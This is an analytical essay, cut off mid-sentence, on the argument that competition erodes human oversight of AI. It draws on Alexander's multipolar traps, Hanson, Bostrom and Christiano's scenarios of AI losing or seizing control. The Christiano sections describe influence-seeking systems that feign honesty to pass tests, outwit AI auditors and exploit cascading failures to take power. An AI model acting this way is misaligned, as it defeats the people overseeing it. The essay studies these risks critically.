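# How competition may select against human oversight of AI

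## The argument, premise by premise

Human oversight of AI is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system or an automated organization does. Since about 2014, several writers have argued that competition will make this oversight rare. Firms, states and AI agents compete, and human checks take time and money, so competitors that do without them will tend to win, even if nobody wants that result. The argument doesn't depend on a rebellious AI system or a reckless executive.

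Two software companies might run the same AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. At one company, an engineer approves every command before the agent executes it, so the agent stops during the engineer's lunch and overnight. The rival turns approvals off, and its agent works until morning and leaves finished changes for someone to read. If customers care mostly about price and speed, the rival wins business, and a manager at the slower company has to explain why the approvals are worth the delay.

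Something close to this happened in August 2026, when the AI company Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of asking the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users of the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. That figure comes from the vendor, and the most productive teams may have adopted the feature first, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much approvals slow teams down. One customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and found three sets of changes waiting.

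The general argument goes as follows:

1. Human oversight costs time or money.
2. At least one competitor is able and willing to drop it.
3. Competitors that drop it grow faster than the rest, or the rest copy them.
4. Nothing restores the oversight that competitors have dropped.
5. So oversight becomes rare, whether or not anyone prefers that.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) come close to stating the argument in this form. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies that hand substantial control to AI, possibly until they can't compete at all. They also doubt that regulators will correct this, because AI may develop faster than regulators adapt, and because firms that grow rich on AI can use the money to shape policy. The argument describes a multipolar trap, in which each competitor gains by giving up something they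 all value, and all end up without it.

### Oversight, selection and fitness

Oversight varies in strength. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual division: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and steps in at exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. The rival in the example still has some oversight because somebody reads the finished work, but its people have moved from in the loop to over the loop. Less approval can also come with more intervention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer single steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

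So a claim that oversight is becoming rare has to specify which kind. The decline of step-by-step approval in programming is fairly good evidence about that kind of oversight, but weak evidence about whether people will keep the ability to "adjust or halt" a misbehaving system (International AI Safety Report, quoted in Overman and Bayati, 2025, *The Oversight Game*). The gravest versions of the argument concern that ability.

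Selection happens when some kinds of system become more common because they survive longer, grow faster or are copied more often than others. Nobody has to do the selecting. The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road has the stations can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveler planned it.

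Fitness is the rate at which a kind of system spreads, whatever its merits. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also uses the word for the degree to which an AI system propagates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, opponents of Darwin have long complained that if "fitter" just means "reproduces faster", then the survival of the fittest is an empty truth. Similarly, the claim that unsupervised AI will spread because it is fitter explains nothing until somebody shows, on independent grounds, that the lack of supervision causes the faster spread.

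### How competition acts, and on what

Competition can remove oversight by eliminating the firms that keep it. In Alchian's account, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of what their managers intended. Survival depends on performance against actual rivals: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If every firm kept its approvals, none would be at a disadvantage, so the argument needs only one competitor willing to drop them. But a supervised firm that still makes a profit may lose market share for decades without going under.

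Imitation is quicker. Alchian observed that managers who can't tell what caused a rival's success will copy whatever the successful firms have in common. If the leading firms happen to have dropped approvals, others may follow even if dropping them did not contribute to the lead. Luck can also look like skill for a long time. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off to match coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair plays until its first winner is level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing.

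Competitors may also give up oversight because they fear losing, before any of them has lost. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) tells a fictional story about military leaders who have insisted for years on a human in the loop. They would prefer all countries to automate less, but they phase the humans out anyway because they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. There is a milder version in business. MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* presents a book by Paul Cheek, which argues that companies lose ground when they keep humans in the loop on decisions AI can make more efficiently. A manager who believes this will drop the checks whether or not it is true.

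When a firm gives up human oversight because it fears losing to rivals, this isn't strictly selection, because the change doesn't result from differences in growth or survival. A mistaken forecast can lead a firm to remove oversight just as effectively as a correct one. Credible assurance that rivals will keep their own checks could relieve the fear, but it wouldn't help a firm that is already losing customers.

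The three kinds of competitor also differ. Firms fail, copy each other and worry about rivals, so every route applies to them. States seldom disappear, and fear is probably the main route among them. In an illustration with invented numbers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of powerful AI if they thought holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. AI agents spread by copying, at little more than the cost of computing. The relevant trait in a firm is whether it has an approval rule, but in an agent it might be how well it performs unchecked or how hard it is to remove. Hendrycks compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one so tightly built into daily operations that turning it off is inconvenient, and expects the second to last. Such an agent could spread among firms that all still have approval rules on paper, so evidence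 about firms doesn't settle whether competition favors agents that are harder to oversee.

### How large the advantage has to be

Suppose unsupervised firms start with 10% of a market. They grow 12% a period and everyone else grows 10%. The ratio of unsupervised to supervised business starts at 1 to 9, and each period multiplies it by 1.12/1.10. The two groups are equal when that factor, compounded over *n* periods, reaches 9:

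*n* = ln 9 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 122

If the unsupervised firms grow 30% a period instead, the factor is 1.30/1.10 and *n* is about 13. If a period is a year, the present generation of managers would face the problem themselves. With the smaller advantage it would take 122 years, and regulators, customers and the technology itself would all change many times before then. The starting share matters much less than the growth advantage, since starting from 1% rather than 10% only about doubles *n* in either case.

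The supervised firms in this example grow 10% every period and no firm goes bankrupt, but the share of the economy that people closely supervise still shrinks.

Copying can spread unsupervised operation even when all firms grow at the same rate. If one in ten of the remaining supervised firms drops its checks each period, out of imitation or fear, unsupervised firms pass half the market in the sixth period. How widely firms believe in an advantage can therefore matter more than how large it is.

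Accidents also change the outcome. Suppose the unsupervised firms grow 12% in nineteen periods out of twenty, and in the twentieth each loses a quarter of its business because of a flaw in an AI model they all use. Their simple average growth is still a little above 10%, but their compound growth rate is only about 9.8%, so they lose share to the cautious firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a biological parallel, in which two organisms both average two offspring a year. The one that has two every year has 1,024 descendants after ten generations (the entry prints 512, one doubling short), while the one that alternates between one and three has 243.

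This protection depends on the accident striking all unsupervised firms at once. If the same losses fall on different firms at different times, the unsupervised group grows at the simple average rate and keeps a tiny advantage, which would take about 1,600 periods to produce a majority. When the advantage is large, even a shared accident doesn't protect supervised firms. Unsupervised firms that grow 30% in good periods and lose a quarter of their business every twentieth period still reach half the market after about 16 periods.

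Economic theory gives a related reason to doubt that firms that drop oversight will take over, even if dropping it is more profitable on average. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews models of which firms survive market competition. In one, by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, the policy that maximizes a firm's expected profit doesn't maximize its chance of long-run survival, because paying out dividends leaves too small a reserve to cover a run of losses. Blume and Easley also describe their own result that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because relative profitability shifts as prices respond to which firms are in the market.

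### Does oversight cost more than it saves?

Oversight clearly costs a competitor something, but the argument requires that it cost more than it brings in. Oversight might instead raise a competitor's fitness by preventing expensive errors or winning customers' trust.

For fast, routine work the case against human approval is strong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of a system that patches a security flaw in seconds. Waiting for human approval would slow that system down, and the paper predicts that firms will remove the step for that reason. Human approval may also add little safety. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and put one clearly dangerous command among the prompts each of them reviewed. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it only about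 5% of the time. A company that drops a check this weak loses little safety, though engineers guarding their own code might do better than these testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

The same data also offer some support for human judgment. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to engage when the question is worth their attention, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The difference in rejection rates suggests that the burden of oversight depends a good deal on its design. Overman and Bayati model an agent that chooses when to ask and a human who chooses when to look. In their tests on tool-use tasks, a trained pair learned to concentrate checks on the risky steps and reduced safety violations. However, a language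 model played the human, and the overseer could intervene only when the agent asked, so the benefit depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Trust is a weaker defense of oversight than it first appears. Gurtu (2026), the chief executive of an AI vendor, writes in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie* that business buyers look for a human in the loop before they sign. If so, offering oversight helps vendors win sales. But Gurtu also thinks that in most implementations the phrase is closer to marketing than engineering. Where buyers can't tell real oversight from the label, a vendor who uses the label and saves the cost of real oversight has the advantage.

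Errors protect oversight only to the extent that they harm the competitor who makes them, because only that harm reduces the competitor's fitness. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition erodes safety, citing the Ford Pinto, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, and the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands. These cases also show that carelessness can be ruinously expensive, though much of the harm fell on people outside the company. Hendrycks grants that there are some economic incentives to make AI safer but judges that the desire for performance outweighs them. The balance may well differ between industries.

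Oversight can also decay without competition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that overseers need. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner in the energy industry expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew, and did not mention competitors. Such decay makes oversight less valuable, so organisations lose less by dropping it once competition arrives. But because the decay can happen without competition, a fall in oversight isn't, on its own, evidence that competition caused it.

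The move away from human oversight also doesn't appear to be one-way. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of surveyed companies with autonomous agents allowed some production changes without human review or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Two monthly surveys are thin evidence, however.

The published versions of the argument mostly share these premises but differ in which one they focus on defending. Hendrycks concentrates on the claim that AI agents with fewer constraints spread faster, and Kulveit and colleagues on the claim that nothing will restore human influence. The earliest versions, from 2014, assume that restraint puts a competitor at a disadvantage and focus on why competitors who can all foresee the result still fail to prevent it.

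## The Moloch essays and the multipolar trap

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, asks who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it. Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex at the time. His question about institutions is adapted from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Ginsberg asks what broke open people's skulls and ate up their imagination, and answers that it was Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice.

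Alexander's answer is that nobody has to. He imagines a country where every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the system but complies for fear of the others. Moloch is a deliberate fiction for cases like this, in which people reacting to one another produce an outcome that looks as though somebody malicious had chosen it. Thinking of the system as an agent, Alexander writes, "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent."

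Most of his examples, unlike the shock country, involve competition. In these multipolar traps, as he defines them, competitors who refuse to sacrifice a shared value die out. The survivors end up in about the same position relative to each other as before, but without the value they sacrificed.

### The fish farms

The clearest example appears in full in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism that Alexander had written about five years earlier. A thousand companies each run one fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month before any losses from pollution. Each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm, its own included, by $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each earns $700.

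Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. When *k* farms are running without filters, the monthly profits are:

- without a filter: 1,000 − *k*
- with a filter: 700 − *k*

A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to his own extra waste, so he gains $299 however many others have already disconnected. His waste also costs each of the other 999 farms $1, but he doesn't bear those losses. Foreseeing the outcome doesn't change his gain. Once 301 farms have disconnected, the polluters earn $699 each, less than they did when everyone filtered. At 400, the case described in the FAQ, polluters earn $600 and filter users $300. The polluters still have no reason to reconnect. The last farmer with a filter would be losing $299 a month and could break even by turning it off.

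A voluntary pact to use filters doesn't solve the problem either. If every farmer signs except Mike, he earns $999 and the signatories start to envy him. In the Slate Star Codex example, Steve declares himself King of the Lake and threatens force against anyone without a filter.

The trap depends heavily on the number of owners, which the example holds fixed. An owner of *m* farms who turns off one filter saves $300 and loses $*m*, so an owner of more than 300 farms will keep the filters running without being forced to. Three equal owners would keep the lake clean, but four would pollute it. A few large AI companies might therefore show more restraint than a thousand small ones. But this holds only if the companies themselves bear the harm from dropping oversight, and much of it could fall on the public.

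### Traps with and without selection

In the fish farm story, the farmers see Steve's profits and copy him. No farm goes bankrupt or takes over another. Only some of the other thirteen cases in Alexander's essay work this way, and the difference affects what could get people out of the trap.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The game has two fixed players, and no strategy spreads through a population. The fish farm example is the same game with a thousand players.

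Incentives also drive arms races, but they are often different ones. Alexander says large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defense, and that any country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbor that spent more. Governments that would exploit a disarmed rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Others would gladly disarm if they could be sure everyone else had. Reliable inspection could reassure the second kind, but the first kind would still cheat. Conquest can make an arms race select among states, though in peacetime they all survive and just waste the money.

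The Malthusian trap works by selection. Alexander imagines rats that reach an empty island, live well and make art until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art. No rat had to decide that art wasn't worth the time, and an artistic rat who understood the process couldn't stop it by continuing to paint. Cancer works in the same way, since cells that put their resources into copying themselves crowd out the rest. In Alexander's account, agriculture also spread this way, because farming peoples displaced foragers whether or not farmers lived better.

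In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions cut taxes and regulations to attract business. Officials are responding to an incentive, but governments that refuse also lose revenue until more compliant ones replace them, so selection and incentives have the same effect. Similarly, Alexander's sweatshop owner may cut wages because he fears bankruptcy, or keep them up and go bankrupt.

The last four cases are education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress. Alexander himself says competition in these cases is too weak to drive anyone to subsistence. Scientists, for example, might all prefer stricter statistical standards, but none wants to be the first to adopt them and publish duller results. This bad equilibrium can last a long time without getting worse.

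People can escape an incentive trap by changing the payoffs, and they may avoid it entirely if they care enough about each other. Decency among only some competitors doesn't protect against selection, because the others replace them. Either every competitor has to show restraint or something has to keep the unrestrained from growing. But selection also requires more than a bad incentive does. Competitors must differ in lasting ways, their successors or imitators must inherit or copy those differences, and the differences must have enough time to add up. Alexander's definition, in which those who refuse "die out", fits the rats much better than it fits the prisoners or the scientists.

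### What has held competition back

Unlike the rats, people have not yet lost most of what they value to competition. Alexander gives four reasons for this, and he expects technology to weaken all of them.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until their numbers catch up with the food. Humanity has been living through a similar period of plenty, which leaves room for art and philosophy. Digital agents that can copy themselves would use up the surplus far faster than people can.

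Physical limits also make some kinds of ruthlessness pointless. A slave owner who denies his slaves food and sleep soon gets less work out of them. But a robot needs neither, and drugs or tracking devices might let an owner push people further than he can now.

Competitors also need to satisfy people, which Alexander calls utility maximization. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to produce coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take, so competition pushes it to serve both groups. But sales are only a proxy for customers' welfare. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition favors using it. If a robot picks coffee more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer anyone a decent job. Alexander expects this to happen across the economy as machines outperform people, until most people have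 nothing to offer as workers and little to spend as customers.

Scott Alexander trusts coordination more than any other restraint. By coordination he means agreements with some way of enforcing them, including social codes and guilds as well as governments. He accepts that the internet helps people organize, but thinks new technology will also produce markets that no government can trace or stop. He also thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would hold more than half of the available force and couldn't be bound by anyone's rules. A country that isolates itself to protect its values still has to deal with foreign competitors that don't protect theirs. He proposes a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

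Human oversight of AI fits the essay's pattern of values endangered by competition, though it isn't on the essay's list, which includes art, love and consciousness. The restraints the essay describes apply here too. A firm with comfortable profits can afford engineers who approve what its AI agents do, even if a rival saves the money. Firms can cut supervision only so far if their agents break things when nobody is watching. Customers may insist on human checks, and a law may require them. Thinner margins would weaken the first of these restraints, and more reliable agents would weaken the second. Customers would matter less in an economy where automated businesses sold mostly to one another. The law would still apply, but not to foreign competitors outside its reach.

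Oversight differs from the rats' art in two ways. Alexander assumes that art does nothing for a rat's survival, but oversight sometimes benefits a competitor more than it burdens them, and the rat story doesn't apply in those cases. Losing oversight is also more serious than losing art. A society that has given up art could decide to take it up again, but people need some ability to correct and stop automated systems in order to reverse any other bad trade-off those systems have made.

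### Earlier and later versions

Alexander was drawing on older work that is more explicit about its assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson applied selection to the settlement of space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonies around stars that launch "seeds" to found new colonies further out. Colonists differ in what they want, nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, and the process runs for a very long time. Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, *T* the time between them, and *G* the average number of surviving seeds that each colony delivers to the next stop. The colonists at the frontier will be those whose behavior solves:

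maximize *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1

If colonists at the frontier could keep up their speed and still multiply, so that *G* was above 1, some of them could give up a little of that growth to go faster. Their descendants would then become the new frontier. This continues until a frontier colony leaves only one successor on average, even though it launches a great many seeds. Hanson can predict what colonists at the frontier do without knowing what the first colonists wanted, because selection has removed everyone who spent resources on anything that slowed them down.

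The result depends on its assumptions. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops and so pass through many generations. Settlers who made a few very long jumps would be under less evolutionary pressure and might behave differently. A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium discusses how large an advantage pure expanders would really have over a civilization that also wanted to fill its star systems with happy people. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson himself says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

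*The Future of Human Evolution*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), came closer to the question of oversight. It describes a society of uploads, human minds running as software, who buy more and more of their mental abilities from specialist suppliers. First they stop doing their own arithmetic, then they hire a module to put their thoughts into words, and finally they let "executive-modules" scan their goals and manage their lives. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so they lose out to the others. The resulting society may be rich and extremely capable but have no conscious beings left to benefit.

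Bostrom distinguishes two ways the slower type can be outcompeted. It may die out, or it may keep its numbers while its share of the world's wealth shrinks toward zero, as the supervised firms' share did in the earlier growth example. He also notes that merely expecting to lose can make a group give up what it values. He sees no strong reason to think either that these outcomes are the default or that they aren't. If they are, he argues, only a world order with a single highest decision-maker could prevent them. He suggests that some technologies, such as better surveillance and lie detection, could make that kind of coordination easier.

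Alexander's *Ascended Economy* (2016), published two years after the Moloch essay, describes how a whole economy might drift away from human purposes. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program, and each change increases profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. In the simplest version, one firm makes mining robots from steel, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two keep trading and growing without any human customers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later developed a similar scenario called the "production web".

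Alexander explicitly describes a loss of oversight here, since he expects such companies to be close to impossible to regulate. His example is a ride-hailing service that runs itself, takes payment in cryptocurrency and pays anyone who supplies it with computing power. If a government arrested the programmer, the service would carry on. He also gives a good argument against his own scenario. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones have to sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the bottom of the chain, so a closed loop of companies trading only with each other could form only by accident. He allows that small mismatches might build up over a hundred layers of companies. But he doesn't expect the future to look like this, because superintelligence would probably arrive before such an economy had time to form.

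### The reply, and how far the essay gets

Around the end of 2015 the blog Nintil published a long reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. Its author, who writes as Artir, thinks Alexander treats several different problems as one. People who bid more than a dollar for a dollar bill mostly don't understand the auction, and one person could save them by explaining it. Artir attributes gambling in Las Vegas, which Alexander presents as a monument to bad incentives, more to human biology. Even the shock country might not last, because someone could tell their family over dinner that the system is absurd, the family wouldn't kill one of its own, and the idea could spread from one trusted group to another.

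The central objection is that people aren't wholly selfish. Nintil suggests that much of the pessimism disappears if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Family members cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and so, in many cases, do actual prisoners. But that much goodwill wouldn't keep a fish farmer from disconnecting his filter. If he values a neighbor's dollar at five cents, the $999 of damage he does to the others counts as a loss of about $50 to him, while he gains $299 by disconnecting. He would have to value his neighbors' dollars at about 30 cents each to leave the filter on. A smaller amount of goodwill might still get the farmers to negotiate an agreement, and that may be enough for the objection to succeed.

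Nintil proposes a contract for the lake that binds nobody until all thousand farmers have signed, after which a court fines anyone who turns off a filter. Mike's strategy no longer works, because refusing to sign means earning nothing instead of $700. But the contract gives every farmer a veto. The reply acknowledges that one of them could demand payment for his signature, and in principle he could ask each of the others for almost $700 a month. If 950 signatures were enough, nobody would have a veto, but the fifty farmers outside the pact would earn $950 each while the members earned $650. The court also has much of the role that Alexander gave to the king. Both writers think the farmers need an outside enforcer, but they disagree about whether it has to be a government with general powers.

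The record of real traps is mixed. Nintil's reply cites studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, and mentions companies that merged instead of continuing to fight, as PayPal and its rival X.com did in 2000, when both feared that a financial crash would ruin them. It also acknowledges some evidence of a race to the bottom in labor regulation. Slate Star Codex, however, cites the northern cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen were warned but kept fishing until the stock collapsed. Fisheries with government quotas have done much better.

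The most impressive escape is from the Malthusian trap. Incomes in rich countries have risen far above subsistence while birth rates have fallen below replacement. Nintil admits that nobody planned this. Bostrom had already explained why it might not last. It depends on people wanting fewer children than they could support and on children taking years to grow up, and neither limit applies to software that can copy itself in moments. The reply leaves emulated minds and badly designed superintelligence as unsolved problems, so its optimism covers the traps that existed in 2015 but not the ones most relevant to AI.

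The fish-farm example proves that, with those payoffs, well-informed people with ordinary motives arrive at a result that every one of them rejects. So even if everyone wanted to keep AI under human oversight, that wouldn't guarantee that anyone did. Alexander's fourteen examples of traps only illustrate his much larger claim, that competition will continue until people have traded away everything they can. He made no comparable count of the traps people avoided, and he doesn't estimate how strong the competition has to be or how long the process takes. Near the end he remarks that humane values have somehow survived so far and that no one knows exactly how. If that is right, his four restraints may not be the whole explanation, and it is hard to be confident that technology will remove a protection nobody has fully identified.

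## Christiano's two ways of losing control

Alexander drew most of his traps from economics and biology. The next influential version of the argument, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), starts from machine learning. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubts the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He describes two other failures. In the "whimper", society gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it. In the "bang", AI systems that seek influence spread until some shock sets off a breakdown from which people can't recover.

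Both stories assume that researchers fail to achieve intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. But in the discussion after the post, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The whimper

Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand the question. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, since it can try far more strategies than people can.

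A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. One of Christiano's examples is using reported crime to stand in for actual crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. Extra patrols would prevent 1,000 burglaries and lower the reported figure from 5,000 to 4,500. Making residents report burglaries through a tedious online form would prevent none, but if it cut the reporting rate from 50% to 40%, the reported figure would drop to 4,000. Software that tries both and keeps whichever lowers the figure more would adopt the form, even though a police chief who cares about burglary would reject it.

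Early on, such software may do a lot of good, because preventing burglaries is one way to reduce reports of them. When people notice that it has also started to discourage reports, they can fix the proxy. The city might ban the form, count complaints against the police and survey residents about how safe they feel. Christiano expects fixes like these to work for a while. But complaints and feelings of safety are proxies too, and the police can improve both measures by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. He thinks law enforcement would eventually coerce and manipulate citizens.

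The repairs eventually fail because the people writing them have to understand what the system is doing. As the system grows more complex, this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the job to machine learning as well. The software that repairs proxies then needs its own measurable objective. It may plan further ahead than the original software, but it has the same flaw. By this stage, anyone attempting a large reform also faces resistance from millions of automated systems whose targets the reform would hurt.

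People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. They would actually be getting richer for a while. Christiano allows that educated observers could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Voters might sense a problem and demand change without knowing what to change.

One reader of the post asked why AI would make the problem worse, since organizations already chase bad measures. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favors goals with quick feedback. He agreed that this was true of current techniques but not necessarily of advanced AI in general. Another reader expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning. If that help kept pace with the growing complexity, people could keep fixing their proxies, and the whimper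 would stall early.

### How much the whimper depends on competition

Competition plays a fairly small role in this story. It comes up most directly when Christiano discusses states that try to slow down. He writes that some may really do so, but they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

Most of the rest of the whimper could happen without rivals. A world government with no competitors could still tell its software to minimize reported burglary and end up with the same failure. So the whimper isn't mainly a multipolar trap, because nobody has to give up oversight to gain an advantage. Officials keep their formal powers but no longer understand enough to use them well. The whimper relies on competition mainly for the last premise of the general argument, that nothing restores the oversight people have lost.

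Even that premise depends on more than competition. A world government could stop without falling behind a rival, but it would first have to notice that something was wrong, and Christiano points out that the automated systems would be optimizing for the appearance of prosperity, among other goals.

Competition matters more in business, where it forces firms to pursue a particular proxy, profit. A police department can drop a misleading target when its chief loses faith in it, but a company can't ignore profit for long and stay in business. Christiano expects the pursuit of profit to turn eventually into manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. A firm that refused to do these things would be at a disadvantage, like the last fish farmer with a filter. Without competition, the whimper would still be possible, but people who recognized it would find it easier to reverse.

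### The bang

The second story concerns influence-seeking, behavior that tends to expand a system's own power, whatever task it was given. Christiano compares it to that of corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does, and training searches through huge numbers of policies for those that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world, some of them may seek influence. These would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence later.

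Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training improves policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goal before any policy is sophisticated enough to raise its score by seeking influence. Even so, a policy with a slightly wrong idea of the goal could later improve its score either by correcting the idea or by seeking influence a little more, and nothing in training favors the correction. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

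Testing for good behavior may not help. If developers give more authority to systems that seem honest and straightforward, then seeming that way becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks authority. A careless test can make matters worse, because influence-seeking systems would try hardest to pass it.

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems", and they work only while the suppressor understands more than the systems it polices. A bank auditor can catch a fraudulent clerk if he knows more about fraud than the clerk does. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, only other AI systems could do the auditing. Those auditors would be trained similarly and might seek influence themselves.

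In the early stages, influence-seekers would mostly be useful and look harmless, because that is how they gain influence. A few might fail dramatically, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. People would probably understand the danger in general terms but struggle to judge its size, and they might put off expensive precautions until a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

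Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Influence-seekers may then gain more from controlling what remains after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start such a failure. A few systems would misbehave in response to the shock, creating stranger conditions that cause others to fail, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

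This last step is the least secure. One reader objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose in a collapse, and so would have reason to police each other. The world may already be unable to recover from simultaneous coups by every national leader, but that doesn't make them likely. Another reader pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The step depends on whether a system expects to gain more from a breakdown than from the existing order, which the post doesn't establish. A third reader complained that Christiano doesn't explain what the failing systems do during the cascade or which shocks people could recover from, and trusted the scenario less as a result.

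Selection is much more important here than in the whimper. It begins during training, where high-scoring policies become more common whether or not the developer has a competitor. It continues across the economy, as customers give more business to automated systems that perform well and engineers copy and adjust them. Christiano thinks the danger is similar in both places. Hendrycks's 2023 argument is mainly about selection in the economy, among AI systems already in use.

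Competition can also protect people in this scenario. Christiano writes that influence-seekers tend to take over unless competition or a deliberate effort suppresses them. Whether people with obedient AI could provide that competition depends on his strategy-stealing assumption, which is that they can gain influence using any strategy an unaligned AI could use.

### Shulman's objection about force

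Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected that the post's wording misled readers about how such a future would end. A *Vox* article had presented the first scenario as one in which people become irrelevant and taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman argued that AI systems pursuing bad proxies or influence would end up controlling military force, and could use it to take people's property or kill them. By then people couldn't fight back even if they were united.

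Christiano largely agreed about the bang. He had meant influence to include control of the military, and he accepted that robot armies were an important part of that story. But he didn't want to make them the focus, because people would probably lose control before any army could defeat a united humanity. He also thought that stressing the army would make unity look like a solution. He disagreed more about the whimper. He thought developers could probably train AI systems not to kill people by checking whether people would find video of the predicted results acceptable. But the video might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for people to see.

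The exchange weakens the idea that the whimper would be a stable, peaceful future. Shulman thought the intermediate states wouldn't last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, and people who had lost the power to do that to lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the period he described in Part I could look quite short to an onlooker. He later clarified that misaligned AI seeking power is the main way the problem becomes permanent. If so, the worst form of the whimper depends on the bang's central claim, that training produces systems that seek influence.

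### Which traits training spreads

Much of the work relevant to that claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts show some trait. Attempts with the trait earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others earn 0.5. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of every attempt in proportion to its reward *w*, the share *T* of attempts with the trait changes by:

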